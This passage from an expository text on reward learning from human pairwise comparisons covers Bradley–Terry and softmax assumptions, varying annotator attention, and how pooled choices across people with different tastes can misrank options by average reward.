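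Asking only about pairs does not solve the problem. If A and a very slightly worse version of it share nearly all their noise, the person will choose A almost every time. The Bradley–Terry estimate of the difference in reward will then be large, even though the true difference is tiny.

### If the link is unknown

An analyst can avoid some of these errors by assuming only that the same strictly increasing link, of unknown shape, applies to every pair. In the usual example, the person chooses A over B as often as B over C. The two reward gaps must then be equal, so A is twice as far above C as B is. If the two probabilities had differed, the analyst would know only which gap was larger.

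Without the logistic assumption, the analyst in the four-option example would learn that the gap from C to A is larger than the gap from C to E, and that the gap from E to B equals the gap from C to E. The data would not determine whether A is above B, which is the ranking the Bradley–Terry estimate gets wrong.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that with enough variety among the answers, comparisons identify the reward up to a positive scale and a constant for each prompt, so they determine the relative sizes of reward gaps. Suppose two rewards fit the same choices, each with its own link. The gaps between answers under the first reward must then be an increasing function m of the gaps under the second. Under both rewards, the gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C. If those two gaps are u and v under the second reward, then m(u + v)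 = m(u) + m(v). If this holds over a continuous range of gaps, m can only multiply them by a constant.

Kallus turns this into several training methods. One finds the best-fitting increasing link for each candidate reward, then picks the candidate with the highest likelihood. Another estimates the link by regressing people's choices on the candidate's reward gaps. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, Kallus varied the link from logistic to one that is nearly flat for small gaps, where the better option has a 56% chance of being chosen at a gap of 1 and 94% at a gap of 2. Policies trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses the Bradley–Terry link, earned less reward as the link moved away from logistic. The regression method did best throughout. Direct preference optimisation showed the same decline in a small test with a language model and simulated preferences on 5,000 prompts,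 but the methods that estimate the link were less stable in that test.

Song and colleagues use another source of information, a continuous feature, such as a discount, that shifts the reward gap by varying amounts. If people choose A at full price as often as B at $3 off, A is worth $3 more to them than B. The feature has to vary over a wide enough range, without gaps in the wrong places. In one of their examples, the feature is always so strongly positive or negative that it decides every comparison by itself, so the choices contain no information about how large the other differences are.

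### If only the majority choice is reliable

In 1975 and 1985, the economist Charles Manski studied an even weaker assumption, that the person chooses the better option in each pair more than half the time. The noise can otherwise have a different distribution for every pair. The choices then identify which option in each pair is better, but not by how much. Manski's maximum-score method selects weights that rank the chosen option above the rejected one as often as possible.

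If the reward is a weighted sum of features that vary enough, this can still identify the weights up to scale. But the error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as many, instead of the usual four. Kallus notes that a flexible reward function is generally not identifiable this way, because the gaps between options' rewards can change size without changing which option in any pair is better.

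Knowing which of two policies is better can still be enough to improve one. In *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025), an algorithm makes a small random change to a policy and collects repeated comparisons of the old and new behaviour. It moves the policy towards the change if most comparisons favour the new version, and away otherwise. Zhang and Ying assume a common increasing link but do not need to know its shape, and prove that the method approaches a point where no small change improves the policy to first order.

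The majority can mislead if the new policy is usually slightly better but occasionally much worse. Zhang and Ying therefore ask evaluators to compare the average returns of batches of trajectories. Larger batches reduce the problem in theory, but people may find them hard to judge.

### Any choices can fit any rewards

If the noise is independent across options and has the same distribution for each, people choose options with higher rewards more often, whatever the shape of that distribution. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that neither condition is enough alone. For any rewards and any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, independent noise with mean zero can produce exactly those probabilities if its distribution may differ between options. Mean-zero noise with the same distribution for every option can also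 produce them if it may be dependent across options.

They proved this for quantal response equilibrium, in which players respond noisily but correctly anticipate how often the others take each action. The result also covers one person choosing alone.

Suppose A's reward is 2 and B's is 1, but the person chooses B 90% of the time. Independent noise with mean zero can produce this. Let B's noise be +1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1, and let A's be +0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability. B's reward plus noise is then 2.5 in 90% of choices, which is higher than A's 2.25 or 1.75. In the other 10% it is −12.5, and the person chooses A. Haile and colleagues show that smooth noise distributions can also match the probabilities exactly.

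With more options, the proof handles them in order. Suppose the target probabilities for A, B and C are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With probability 0.1, the noise boosts A enough to beat the others whatever their noise. Otherwise, it penalizes A enough to put it last, and B then beats C with probability 1/3. B therefore wins 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 of the time, and C wins the remaining 0.6. The boosts and penalties are large enough to outweigh any differences in reward, and they are balanced so that each option's noise averages zero.

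The person who chooses B over A 90% of the time could have noise with the same distribution for both options. For example, A's noise could be uniform between −7.5 and 7.5, and B's noise could be A's plus 1.5, minus 15 whenever that sum exceeds 7.5. B's noise is then also uniform between −7.5 and 7.5. In 90% of choices it exceeds A's by 1.5, which is enough to overcome the reward gap of 1. In the other 10% it is 13.5 lower than A's, so the person chooses A.

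If every set of rewards is compatible with every set of probabilities, an analyst can't learn anything about the rewards from choices from a single menu, not even which option is better. Haile and colleagues contrast this with the economist Steven Berry's result that once the analyst fixes the noise distribution, any choice probabilities imply a unique set of rewards, up to normalisation. An analyst who observes only one menu can therefore fit it perfectly with softmax, but the fit is not evidence that the estimated rewards are correct or that the noise is softmax.

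### Tests that noisy choice can fail

Assuming that the noise stays the same across several situations restricts how often people can choose each option. For example, the analyst can remove options from a menu. If a person chooses A over B 80% of the time and A over C 80% of the time, A's felt value must beat both others at least 60% of the time, so they must choose A from all three options between 60% and 80% of the time. The psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that a full set of inequalities of this kind holds exactly when some joint noise distribution can explain the choices. The test does not require known rewards, and the person who treats copies of A as interchangeable passes it even though they violate softmax.

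Another approach changes the payoffs. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, use a condition called cyclic monotonicity. Let V(u) be the average felt value of the chosen option when the payoffs are u. V is convex, and its slope in each option's payoff is the probability p of choosing that option. A convex function lies above its tangents, so for any two situations 1 and 2,

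V(u₂) ≥ V(u₁) + p₁·(u₂ − u₁).

Adding these inequalities around a cycle of situations cancels the V terms, so the sum of p·(change in payoffs) around the cycle cannot be positive. With two options, this means the person must not choose A less often when its payoff advantage grows. If they choose A 70% of the time when it pays 2 and B pays 1, they must choose it at least 70% of the time when it pays 3 and B still pays 1. The test does not assume any particular noise distribution.

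Melo and colleagues applied the test to laboratory games of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two actions match and the other wins if they differ. The pooled data from all subjects failed the test, but the choices of over half of the subjects were consistent with quantal response when tested individually. People may each follow some noisy choice rule without all following the same one. The test also assumes that the noise does not change with the payoffs and that the experimenter knows how subjects value money, so data could fail it because either assumption is false.

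*Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie, 2024) relaxes the assumption about money. In its experiment, 100 participants each played 200 matching-pennies games with varying payoffs. When only the opponent's payoffs change, the opponent plays differently, which changes the expected value of the player's own actions. The player's responses to these changes reveal the distribution of their noise. That distribution should stay the same when the player's own payoffs change, and the test checks whether it does.

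With logistic noise and reward equal to money, the test rejected quantal response for 70% of participants. Allowing either a flexible noise distribution or a flexible value of money lowered this to about 50%, and allowing both lowered it to 30%. In simulations of people who did follow quantal response, a nominal 5% test that assumed the wrong value of money rejected it in at least 94% of samples of 2,000 choices. Many of the rejections under the standard model may therefore come from its extra assumptions. When simulated players misjudged their opponents, the flexible test still rejected quantal response about 94% of the time or more, with only 200 choices.

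When Hoelzemann and colleagues pooled all participants, the test rejected every version of the model. But versions with flexible noise achieved over 90% of the possible improvement in fit over random guessing. With thousands of choices, a test can detect errors too small to matter much for prediction.

The estimated noise was clearly not logistic. Small and very large errors were more common than under a logistic distribution with the same variance, and moderate errors were less common. The very large errors resemble the random choices in the four-option example, which capped the log odds and made A look worse than B. People also tended to favour the action at the top of the screen, as if it were worth about €3 more. If the same option were always at the top, a reward learner would count that advantage as part of the option's reward.

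## What happens when some comparisons are harder to judge than others?

An annotator can see within seconds that an answer is gibberish, but may need an hour to find a sign error in a long calculation. If annotators rarely spend the hour, they choose almost at random between the flawed calculation and a correct one, even though the correct one is much better, so a single β cannot describe both kinds of comparison.

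Xing therefore lets β differ between pairs. The model also has a default term η for anything that draws people to an option regardless of its reward, such as its place on the screen. The log odds of choosing a over b become

ℓ(a, b) = η(a, b) + β(a, b)(r(a) − r(b)),

where r is the reward the person would assign after taking in all the relevant information.

A nearly even split can now have two causes. People choose A over B 51.2% of the time if A's reward is 0.05 higher and β is 1, or if A's reward is 1 higher and β is 0.05. In the first case it hardly matters which option they get, but in the second they lose a lot whenever they end up with B. Bradley–Terry with a fixed β assigns both pairs the same small reward gap. Xing argues that the differences that are hard to judge are often the important ones, as when a fluent answer is subtly misleading.

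### Paying for information

Rational inattention, an economic theory introduced by Christopher Sims, gives one reason why β might depend on the question. In this theory, a person does not know the rewards in advance and decides how much to learn about them. Each unit of information lowers the person's payoff by λ, and the amount of information is the reduction in the person's uncertainty, measured by entropy.

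Suppose a person knows that one of two answers is better by Δ, and thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. Their uncertainty is log 2. If they study the answers until they can pick the better one with probability p, the remaining uncertainty is H(p), the entropy of the probabilities p and 1 − p. They choose p to maximise

pΔ − λ(log 2 − H(p)).

This objective equals expected reward plus an entropy bonus, up to a constant, so the solution is again the softmax rule, with β = 1/λ. When Δ = 1, the person picks the better answer 73% of the time if λ = 1 and 52.5% of the time if λ = 10. If information is harder to get on some questions than on others, λ is higher on those questions and β is lower.

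Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive the general rule for any number of options and any prior beliefs:

P(y) = P⁰(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Σ P⁰(z) exp(r(z)/λ).

Here P⁰(y) is the probability of choosing y, averaged over all the rewards the person thought possible. If the options look alike beforehand, P⁰ is the same for each and the rule is ordinary softmax. Otherwise, P⁰ shifts the log odds toward the options the person is more likely to choose on average.

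This default can be large. Suppose Δ = 1, λ = 1, and the person starts out 60% confident that A is the better answer. The best strategy then has P⁰(A) = 0.72, which adds 0.93 to the log odds of A. The person chooses A 87% of the time when A is better and 48% of the time when B is better. Someone who starts out at least 73% confident in A always picks A without studying the answers, so their choices carry no information about which answer is better.

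The theory also avoids Debreu's problem with near-duplicates. A person who knows that two options are copies gains nothing by telling them apart, so adding a copy doesn't make the person choose the other options less often.

Xing uses rational inattention to motivate the equation for ℓ, but does not derive it from rational inattention in general. Matějka and McKay's rule gives the choice probabilities for one set of true rewards, and averaging them over several sets does not usually give a logistic curve.

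### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

When β differs between pairs, Bradley–Terry can rank two options in the wrong order even if the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, there are no defaults, and people compare each pair equally often. B and C might solve a problem by the same method, so that C's mistake is easy to see next to B, while A uses a different method and is hard to compare with either.

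| Pair | Reward gap | β | Log odds | Actual chance | Fitted chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.469 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.728 |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.752 |

The fitted chances come from the score equations, which make each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. With β fixed at 1 and r(C) at 0, the equations for A and B are

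σ(r(A) − r(B)) + σ(r(A)) = 0.5987 + 0.5987 = 1.1974,

σ(r(B) − r(A)) + σ(r(B)) = 0.4013 + 0.8808 = 1.2821.

The solution is r(A) = 0.98 and r(B) = 1.11, so the limiting estimate ranks B above A. Xing solves the equations by hand with the approximation σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4, which is accurate for small t. The equations become 2r(A) − r(B) = 0.8 and 2r(B) − r(A) = 1.6, which give r(A) = 1.07 and r(B) = 1.33. Both values are too high, but they still rank B above A.

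B ranks above A because it wins many easily judged comparisons against C. In 100 comparisons of each pair, B wins about 128 times in total and A about 120 times. The balanced design does not keep the ranking correct here, because the link differs between pairs.

The log odds around the cycle sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2 rather than 0, so no reward fits them all, and the estimate depends on which pairs people compare. It would put B 1.6 above A if they compared only A with C and B with C, but A 0.4 above B if they compared only A with B and B with C.

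### Why choices cannot separate reward, attention and defaults

A different estimator cannot solve the general problem, because Xing proves that any rewards, combined with any non-negative values of β, fit the choice probabilities perfectly for some set of defaults. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, which gives log odds of about 0.4. If the default is zero, A's reward could be 0.4 higher than B's with β = 1, or 4 higher with β = 0.1. A's reward could also be 1 lower than B's, with β = 1 and a default of 1.4 in A's favour.

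Collecting more labels of the same kind makes the estimate of the log odds more precise, but it does not reveal how much the reward gap, β and the default each contribute. A larger reward model or a Bayesian prior may favour one explanation over another, even though the choices support them equally.

If the analyst can rule out defaults, each majority shows which option is better. In Xing's example, the analyst could then infer the correct ranking from the three majorities, but not the sizes of the gaps. Showing each pair in both orders cancels a default that depends on position, but not a preference for a familiar format, because the format stays with the answer wherever it appears.

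An experimenter might try to measure β by adding a known bonus to A's reward and dividing the rise in the log odds of A by the bonus. This works if the default stays the same, but a person who must spend effort to get information will take the bonus into account when deciding what to study, which changes the default. In the earlier example with two equally likely cases and λ = 1, a bonus of 0.1 raises the log odds of A by 0.48. The direct effect is only 0.1, and the other 0.38 comes from the default shifting towards A. The experimenter would estimate β as 4.8, when it is 1.

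Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models*, work out what an analyst can learn when people behave this way. Their model has three unknown parts: the payoffs, the person's prior beliefs and the cost of information. If observed variables shift these parts enough, and some variables affect only one part, the analyst can identify the effects of those variables without knowing the prior. The analyst can also identify the prior if people do not differ in unobserved ways. If they do, the analyst must assume that their beliefs are not too far from the truth. Kristensen and Zhu find that, without such restrictions, the analyst can learn very little from choices.

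### How many labels a hidden difference takes

Even if the analyst knows β and there are no defaults, hidden differences take many labels to detect. Suppose A's reward is either δ higher than B's or δ lower, and the analyst wants to decide which, with at most a probability α of being wrong in either case. Xing proves that any method needs at least

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

independent labels. Dividing β by 10 therefore multiplies this minimum by 100.

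For δ = 1 and α = 0.05, the minimum is 4 labels at β = 1, about 324 at β = 0.1 and about 32,400 at β = 0.01. Taking the majority answer requires about three times as many (11, 1,080 and 108,000). At β = 0, no number of labels is enough.

When β is low, giving annotators more time or better tools can be worth more than hiring more of them, because raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of about nine. Choosing which pairs to compare helps less. If annotators split evenly on a pair because nobody can see the difference, their labels are random and contain no information about the reward. An algorithm might still look for such pairs, because under Bradley–Terry with a fixed β, labels are most informative about a reward gap when the two answers are equally likely to win.

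### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for signs of unequal attention in votes from Chatbot Arena. The original data contained 57,477 contests between 64 chatbots. Xing removed ties, kept pairs with at least 100 decisive votes, and took the largest connected part of the comparison graph. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 chatbots, with 43 independent cycles.

Xing then found the rewards that best fit the observed log odds, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. The cyclic share, the fraction of the weighted sum of squared log odds that no rewards can explain, was 4.2%. Sampling noise alone produces some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets of the same size from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. Their average cyclic share was 2.5%, and fewer than 1% had a share of 4.2% or more.

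The result held when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair to 50 or 200. It weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The departure from Bradley–Terry is also small. The best single set of rewards fits the votes worse than the observed frequencies do by 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 after a correction for sampling noise.

Cycles do not show that attention was the cause, because pooling votes from many people and prompts can also create them, as Xing cautions. For example, suppose all voters have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, but half have β = 1 on every comparison and half have β = 3. The pooled log odds are 1.67 for A over B, 1.67 for B over C and 2.74 for A over C. Around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A, the pooled log odds sum to 0.61, although each voter's own log odds sum to zero. Differences in taste can have the same effect.

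Results by type of prompt are also inconclusive. The excess was largest for coding, where the cyclic share was 8.1%, compared with the 4.5% expected from noise (p = 0.088). Xing notes that this fits the attention account, because code is hard to evaluate. But there was no excess for mathematics, where answers can also take a lot of effort to check.

### Estimating β for each annotator

People differ in β. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the true gaps, so the choices reveal each person's β, which ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a gap of one unit, the person with the lowest β is right 61% of the time and the person with the highest is right 94% of the time.

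In reward learning the reward gaps are unknown, but the analyst can still compare annotators who have the same rewards. If one annotator's log odds are twice another's on every pair, the first has twice the β. The overall scale remains arbitrary, and so does the sign if β can be negative. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models that give a negative β to annotators who systematically choose the worse option. To settle the sign, the analyst needs a further assumption, such as that a particular annotator is reliable.

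When each annotator labels only a few pairs, the analyst can instead relate β to the annotators' characteristics. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) models both the reward and β as weighted sums of features. It fixes the scale by giving one part of the formula for β a known, non-zero value. Its algorithm alternates between improving the two sets of weights, and the paper proves that the estimates converge to the true values if the model is right, the features vary enough and the search starts close enough to them.

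When the method was applied to 42,306 comparisons based on ratings by 1,500 people in the PRISM dataset, the estimated β was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline age group, and 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models than for the baseline group on that question. Fluency in English added only 0.01. These figures are hard to interpret because the model assumes that everyone has the same reward function. If a group's tastes differ from the majority's, its choices will follow the shared reward less closely, and the estimated β may be low even for people who choose very consistently.

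### Estimating β for each type of feedback

People may also be more reliable at some kinds of feedback than others. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* estimates a separate β for each kind by asking people to pursue a known reward, then uses the fitted β to infer an unknown one. This works only if people adopt the assigned goal and pursue it as reliably as they pursue their own.

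In simulations of people moving through a grid of coloured squares, setting β too high harmed reward inference more than setting it too low. A high assumed β makes mistakes look almost impossible, so the analyst changes the estimated reward to explain them. The simulations also showed that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations when β is low, and less informative when it is high.

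Seven people then demonstrated routes using deliberately awkward controls and also compared routes. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to request. But fitting β worked no better than setting it to 1 in simulations of people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

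### Estimating β for each prompt or comparison

Khorasani and colleagues estimate the noise scale 1/β for each prompt. Since most prompts have only one pair of answers, they train a single network to predict the scale from features of the prompt, keep its output between 0.5 and 2, and fix the geometric mean at 1. They fit the network by comparing the strength of annotators' preferences to the reward gap implied by a model that was not trained on that prompt.

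In a test on 800 prompts, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained with the learned scales beat one trained with standard direct preference optimisation 65% of the time, according to an automated judge. A model trained the same way but with the scale fixed at 1 beat the standard one 57% of the time. The learned scales therefore helped training, but Khorasani and colleagues caution that they may reflect errors in the models used to fit them as well as noise in people's choices.

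*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* sets β using information from outside the choice data. A language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias influenced each choice, and β falls towards 0 as this probability rises. The paper tests the method on questions designed to trigger biases, with simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with the varying β gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.8% after training with a fixed β.

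This β depends on which answer the annotator chose, as well as on the question. Suppose 75 annotators choose the biased answer and 25 choose the correct one. If all 100 labels have the same positive β, maximum likelihood gives the biased answer the higher reward. If the 75 labels have β = 0.1 and the 25 have β = 0.9, the correct answer's reward is 1.7 higher. The judge's β values have reversed the majority's ranking, so the result depends on whether the judge is right. For the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point.

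## What happens when people want different things?

One annotator likes short answers and another likes long ones. Each may follow the softmax rule exactly with their own reward, but the analyst usually fits a single reward to their pooled choices. That fit generally doesn't converge to the average of their rewards, which would be a natural target.

If β = 1 for everyone and a person's reward for A exceeds their reward for B by Δ, that person chooses A with probability σ(Δ). The pooled probability of choosing A is then the average of σ(Δ) over the population. Maximum likelihood finds the single gap d for which σ(d) equals this average. Because σ is curved, d usually differs from the average of Δ.

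Suppose A is better than B by 1.5 for 65% of people and worse by 4 for the other 35%. The first group chooses A 81.8% of the time and the second 1.8%, so A wins 0.65 × 0.818 + 0.35 × 0.018 = 53.8% of comparisons. Fitting one softmax model to everyone's choices therefore gives A a lead of log(0.538/0.462) = 0.15. But the average gap is 0.65 × 1.5 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.425, so A is worse on average.

The error has no upper limit. If the minority disliked A by 40 instead of 4, the average gap would be −13, but A would still win 53% of comparisons. The minority already rejects A 98% of the time at a gap of 4, so a stronger dislike barely changes its choices.

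### Why the average reward is not identifiable

A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.15 also chooses A 53.8% of the time. If each person answers once and anonymously, the two populations produce the same data, although the average gap is −0.425 in one and 0.15 in the other. No estimator can recover the average, or even its sign, from such data, however many people answer.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that any algorithm that learns from anonymous comparisons will, for at least one population, rank options differently from that population's average reward. Their proof assumes that people always choose the option they prefer. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the result to any continuous link function, including the logistic function.

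Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine, for example, a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The low-income minority badly needs this information, but the fitted reward is still lower for answers that mention the grants.

### Why a balanced fit ranks by Borda score

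Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if there are more than two options and people compare every pair equally often, the pooled fit ranks options by Borda score instead of average reward. As with a wrong link, this happens because the score equation makes each option's fitted wins equal its actual wins. A ridge penalty does not change the ranking, because it only adds to each equation a term that rises with the option's own reward.

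This ranking is correct when everyone has the same reward, but when people differ, an option can have a higher average reward and a lower Borda score. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups who are choosing between summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for the third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
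| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda score | 0.498 | 0.503 | 0.498 |

The fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks medium summaries first, by a margin of 0.013, although they have the lowest average reward. Because the log odds sum to zero around the cycle, the model reproduces the pooled probabilities exactly, so no test of fit would detect the problem.

The Borda score also depends on which options people see. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half the population has rewards of 6, 1 and 4 for A, B and C, and the other half has rewards of 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average, 5, ahead of A's 4.5. Suppose the analyst draws both options in each comparison at random, with A and B equally likely. The fit ranks B first if C makes up 2% of the draws, but A first if C makes up 4%.

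To see how common such reversals might be, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for different groups of respondents from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 20% of the questions, changing how often people saw each option could have changed the Borda ranking. For half of those questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough.

The same problem can arise when people share values but judge answers by different criteria. In the HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged some answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these labels and tested them on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels.

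They also trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each answer. Scoring answers by the low end of this distribution reduced the rate to 13%, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Comparisons alone do not identify both the mean and the spread of each answer's reward, so the predicted spread is more useful for flagging disagreement than for measuring it.

### How strongly each person affects the fit

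Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work out how much each person influences the fitted reward when reward is a weighted sum of features. Let w be a person's weights, v the fitted weights, and x the feature differences in a comparison. The score equation sets the average of σ(v·x)x equal to the average of σ(w·x)x over people. If x is normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the average of σ(w·x)x for one person is k(w)Σw, where k(w) is the average of p(1 − p) over that person's choices. The left side is likewise k(v)Σv, so Σ cancels and v is proportional to the average of k(w)w over people.

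People with strong preferences choose consistently, which makes p(1 − p) small. With a single feature of variance 1, k is 0.207 for a person whose weight is 1 and 0.039 for one whose weight is 10. The second person therefore has less than twice the first person's effect on the fit, despite having ten times the weight.

### When pooled choices still give the right order

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a balanced fit ranks options by average reward even when people disagree, provided that their deviations from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for each option. The result does not hold for some unusual distributions.

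Aouad and colleagues assume instead that people's rewards are spread symmetrically around the average. Suppose the average gap between A and B is t and a person's gap is t + ε, where ε and −ε are equally likely. If t = 0, the pooled chance of choosing A is one half, because each person with a gap of ε is balanced by one with a gap of −ε. The chance rises with t, so the majority prefers A exactly when A's average reward is higher. The opening example violates this assumption, because the majority's gap is 1.9 above the average and the minority's is 3.6 below it.

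Even under symmetry, the pooled Bradley–Terry fit can be biased. Aouad and colleagues therefore choose the reward that agrees with as many individual choices as possible, as in Manski's maximum-score method. The error again shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of comparisons. They tested the method on simulated people modelled on real ones, without imposing symmetry. The learned reward disagreed with the population's average preference on 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% for the Bradley–Terry fit.

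### What repeated answers add

Asking each person twice is enough to distinguish the two populations from the opening example. If everyone prefers A by 0.15, a person chooses A both times with probability 0.538² = 29%. In the divided population, the probability is 0.65 × 0.818² + 0.35 × 0.018² = 43%. This assumes that each person's two answers are independent. People who remember their first answer and repeat it would appear to have stronger preferences than they do.

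Repeated answers can also show whether people disagree at all. An even split may come from two groups with opposite tastes, or from people who see no difference but have to pick one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies how repeated questions and an option to abstain help separate these cases. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a small Malaysian study, Chua, Lee and colleagues let people accept as many answers as they liked. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two of the three answers were each acceptable to a majority of the people who judged them.

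Two answers are not always enough. A person who chooses A with probability p has a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)), which equals the infinite sum

(p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

For example, p³ is the chance that the person chooses A three times in a row. With d answers per person, the analyst can estimate the population average of the first d terms but not of the later ones. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, construct populations with the same averages of p, p², …, p^d but average reward gaps of opposite sign.

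If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the later terms shrink exponentially. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of answers needed per person therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average reward that the analyst wants to detect. No method can improve on this rate. At β = 1, their bound implies that detecting a gap ten times smaller requires at most about seven more answers per person, but also about a hundred times as many people.

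The number of answers needed from each person also depends on how the analyst combines them. Estimating each person's gap by maximum likelihood, capping it at the largest possible value and averaging the results can require a number of answers per person that grows with 1/gap². The cap removes overestimates but leaves underestimates, so the average is biased. Aiyer and Shao avoid this by giving a person who chooses A in w of d answers a score of H(w) − H(d − w), divided by β, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0. Someone who chooses A ten times out of ten scores 2.9 at β = 1, rather than infinity. The average of these scores equals the average, across people, of the sum cut off after d terms.

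These methods need the same person to judge the same pair repeatedly. An early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user across all prompts and pairs. A version that stops at random needs few answers per person on average, between 1 and 2.24 in simulations, but it still needs many from a few people.

### Labels from every group

Suppose the analyst knows which groups exist and gets one label from each group for every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that the analyst can then use the unanimous labels to recover the average reward of equally large groups. The chance that all groups choose A is the product of their separate chances, and likewise for B. The ratio of the two products is exp(ΣΔ), where Δ is a group's reward for A minus its reward for B, and the sum runs over the groups. Among unanimous pairs, the log odds of A therefore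 equal the number of groups times the average Δ.

If two equal groups have gaps of 1.5 and −4, both choose A 1.5% of the time and both choose B 17.9% of the time. The log odds of both choosing A rather than both choosing B are −2.5, and half of that is the correct average gap, −1.25. But the groups disagree the other 81% of the time, and the method discards those choices. With ten groups that each split evenly, all ten would agree only 0.2% of the time.

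Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for a class of methods that train a policy directly on choices, as direct preference optimisation does. If there are more than three groups and the training loss depends on the answers only through the trained policy and the starting one, any loss that gives consistent estimates must ignore every pair on which the groups disagree. A developer who wants to use all the data can train a separate reward model for each group and average them, which takes more training and storage. A developer willing to give up consistency can instead use pairs of labels known to come from the same person to estimate how much tastes vary and partly correct for it.

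### Mixed logit and mixtures of types

Economists usually model differences in taste with mixed logit, in which the weights on features vary across people with some distribution f:

P(y | S) = ∫ [exp(w·x(y)) / Σ exp(w·x(z))] f(w) dw.

The analyst estimates f, the distribution of weights across people, rather than a single set of weights. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that one comparison per person does not identify f. If half the population has weights w and the other half has −w, every comparison splits evenly whatever w is, so the analyst cannot tell these populations apart. Their average weight is always zero, so the example does not show whether one comparison per person identifies the average.

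One choice per person, from three options, can identify f. Suppose the options have values of 1, 0 and −1 on a single feature. If half the people have a weight of 1 on that feature and half have −1, the middle option gets 24% of choices. If the weights are 3 and −3, it gets only 5%, because people with strong tastes avoid the middle. A 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and colleagues, cited by Chidambaram and colleagues, shows that such choices identify the whole distribution if reward is linear in known features and those features vary enough between menus.

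A mixture model instead assumes that people belong to a few types, each with its own rewards. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with at least five options, even anonymous comparisons identify a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types for almost all parameter values. The population split between w and −w is one of the exceptions. When the mixture is identified, the types' rewards and shares determine the average reward.

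Counting unknowns shows why the number of options matters. With two types and five options, there are nine unknowns, made up of four reward differences for each type and the share of the first type. The ten pairs of options supply ten probabilities. With four options, there are seven unknowns but only six probabilities. Three types and five options have 14 unknowns, too many for ten probabilities to determine. The result therefore does not contradict the impossibility theorems, which allow for exceptional populations or any number of types.

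Richer answers make identification easier. Zhang and colleagues show that four options are enough to identify two types if people choose from sets of three or rank all the options. The usual model for rankings, Plackett–Luce, treats a ranking as a series of softmax choices in which the person picks the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. All the choices in one ranking come from the same person, so they show which tastes go together. Even so, *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) warns analysts to be very careful when interpreting the fitted parameters.

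### How much average reward can be lost

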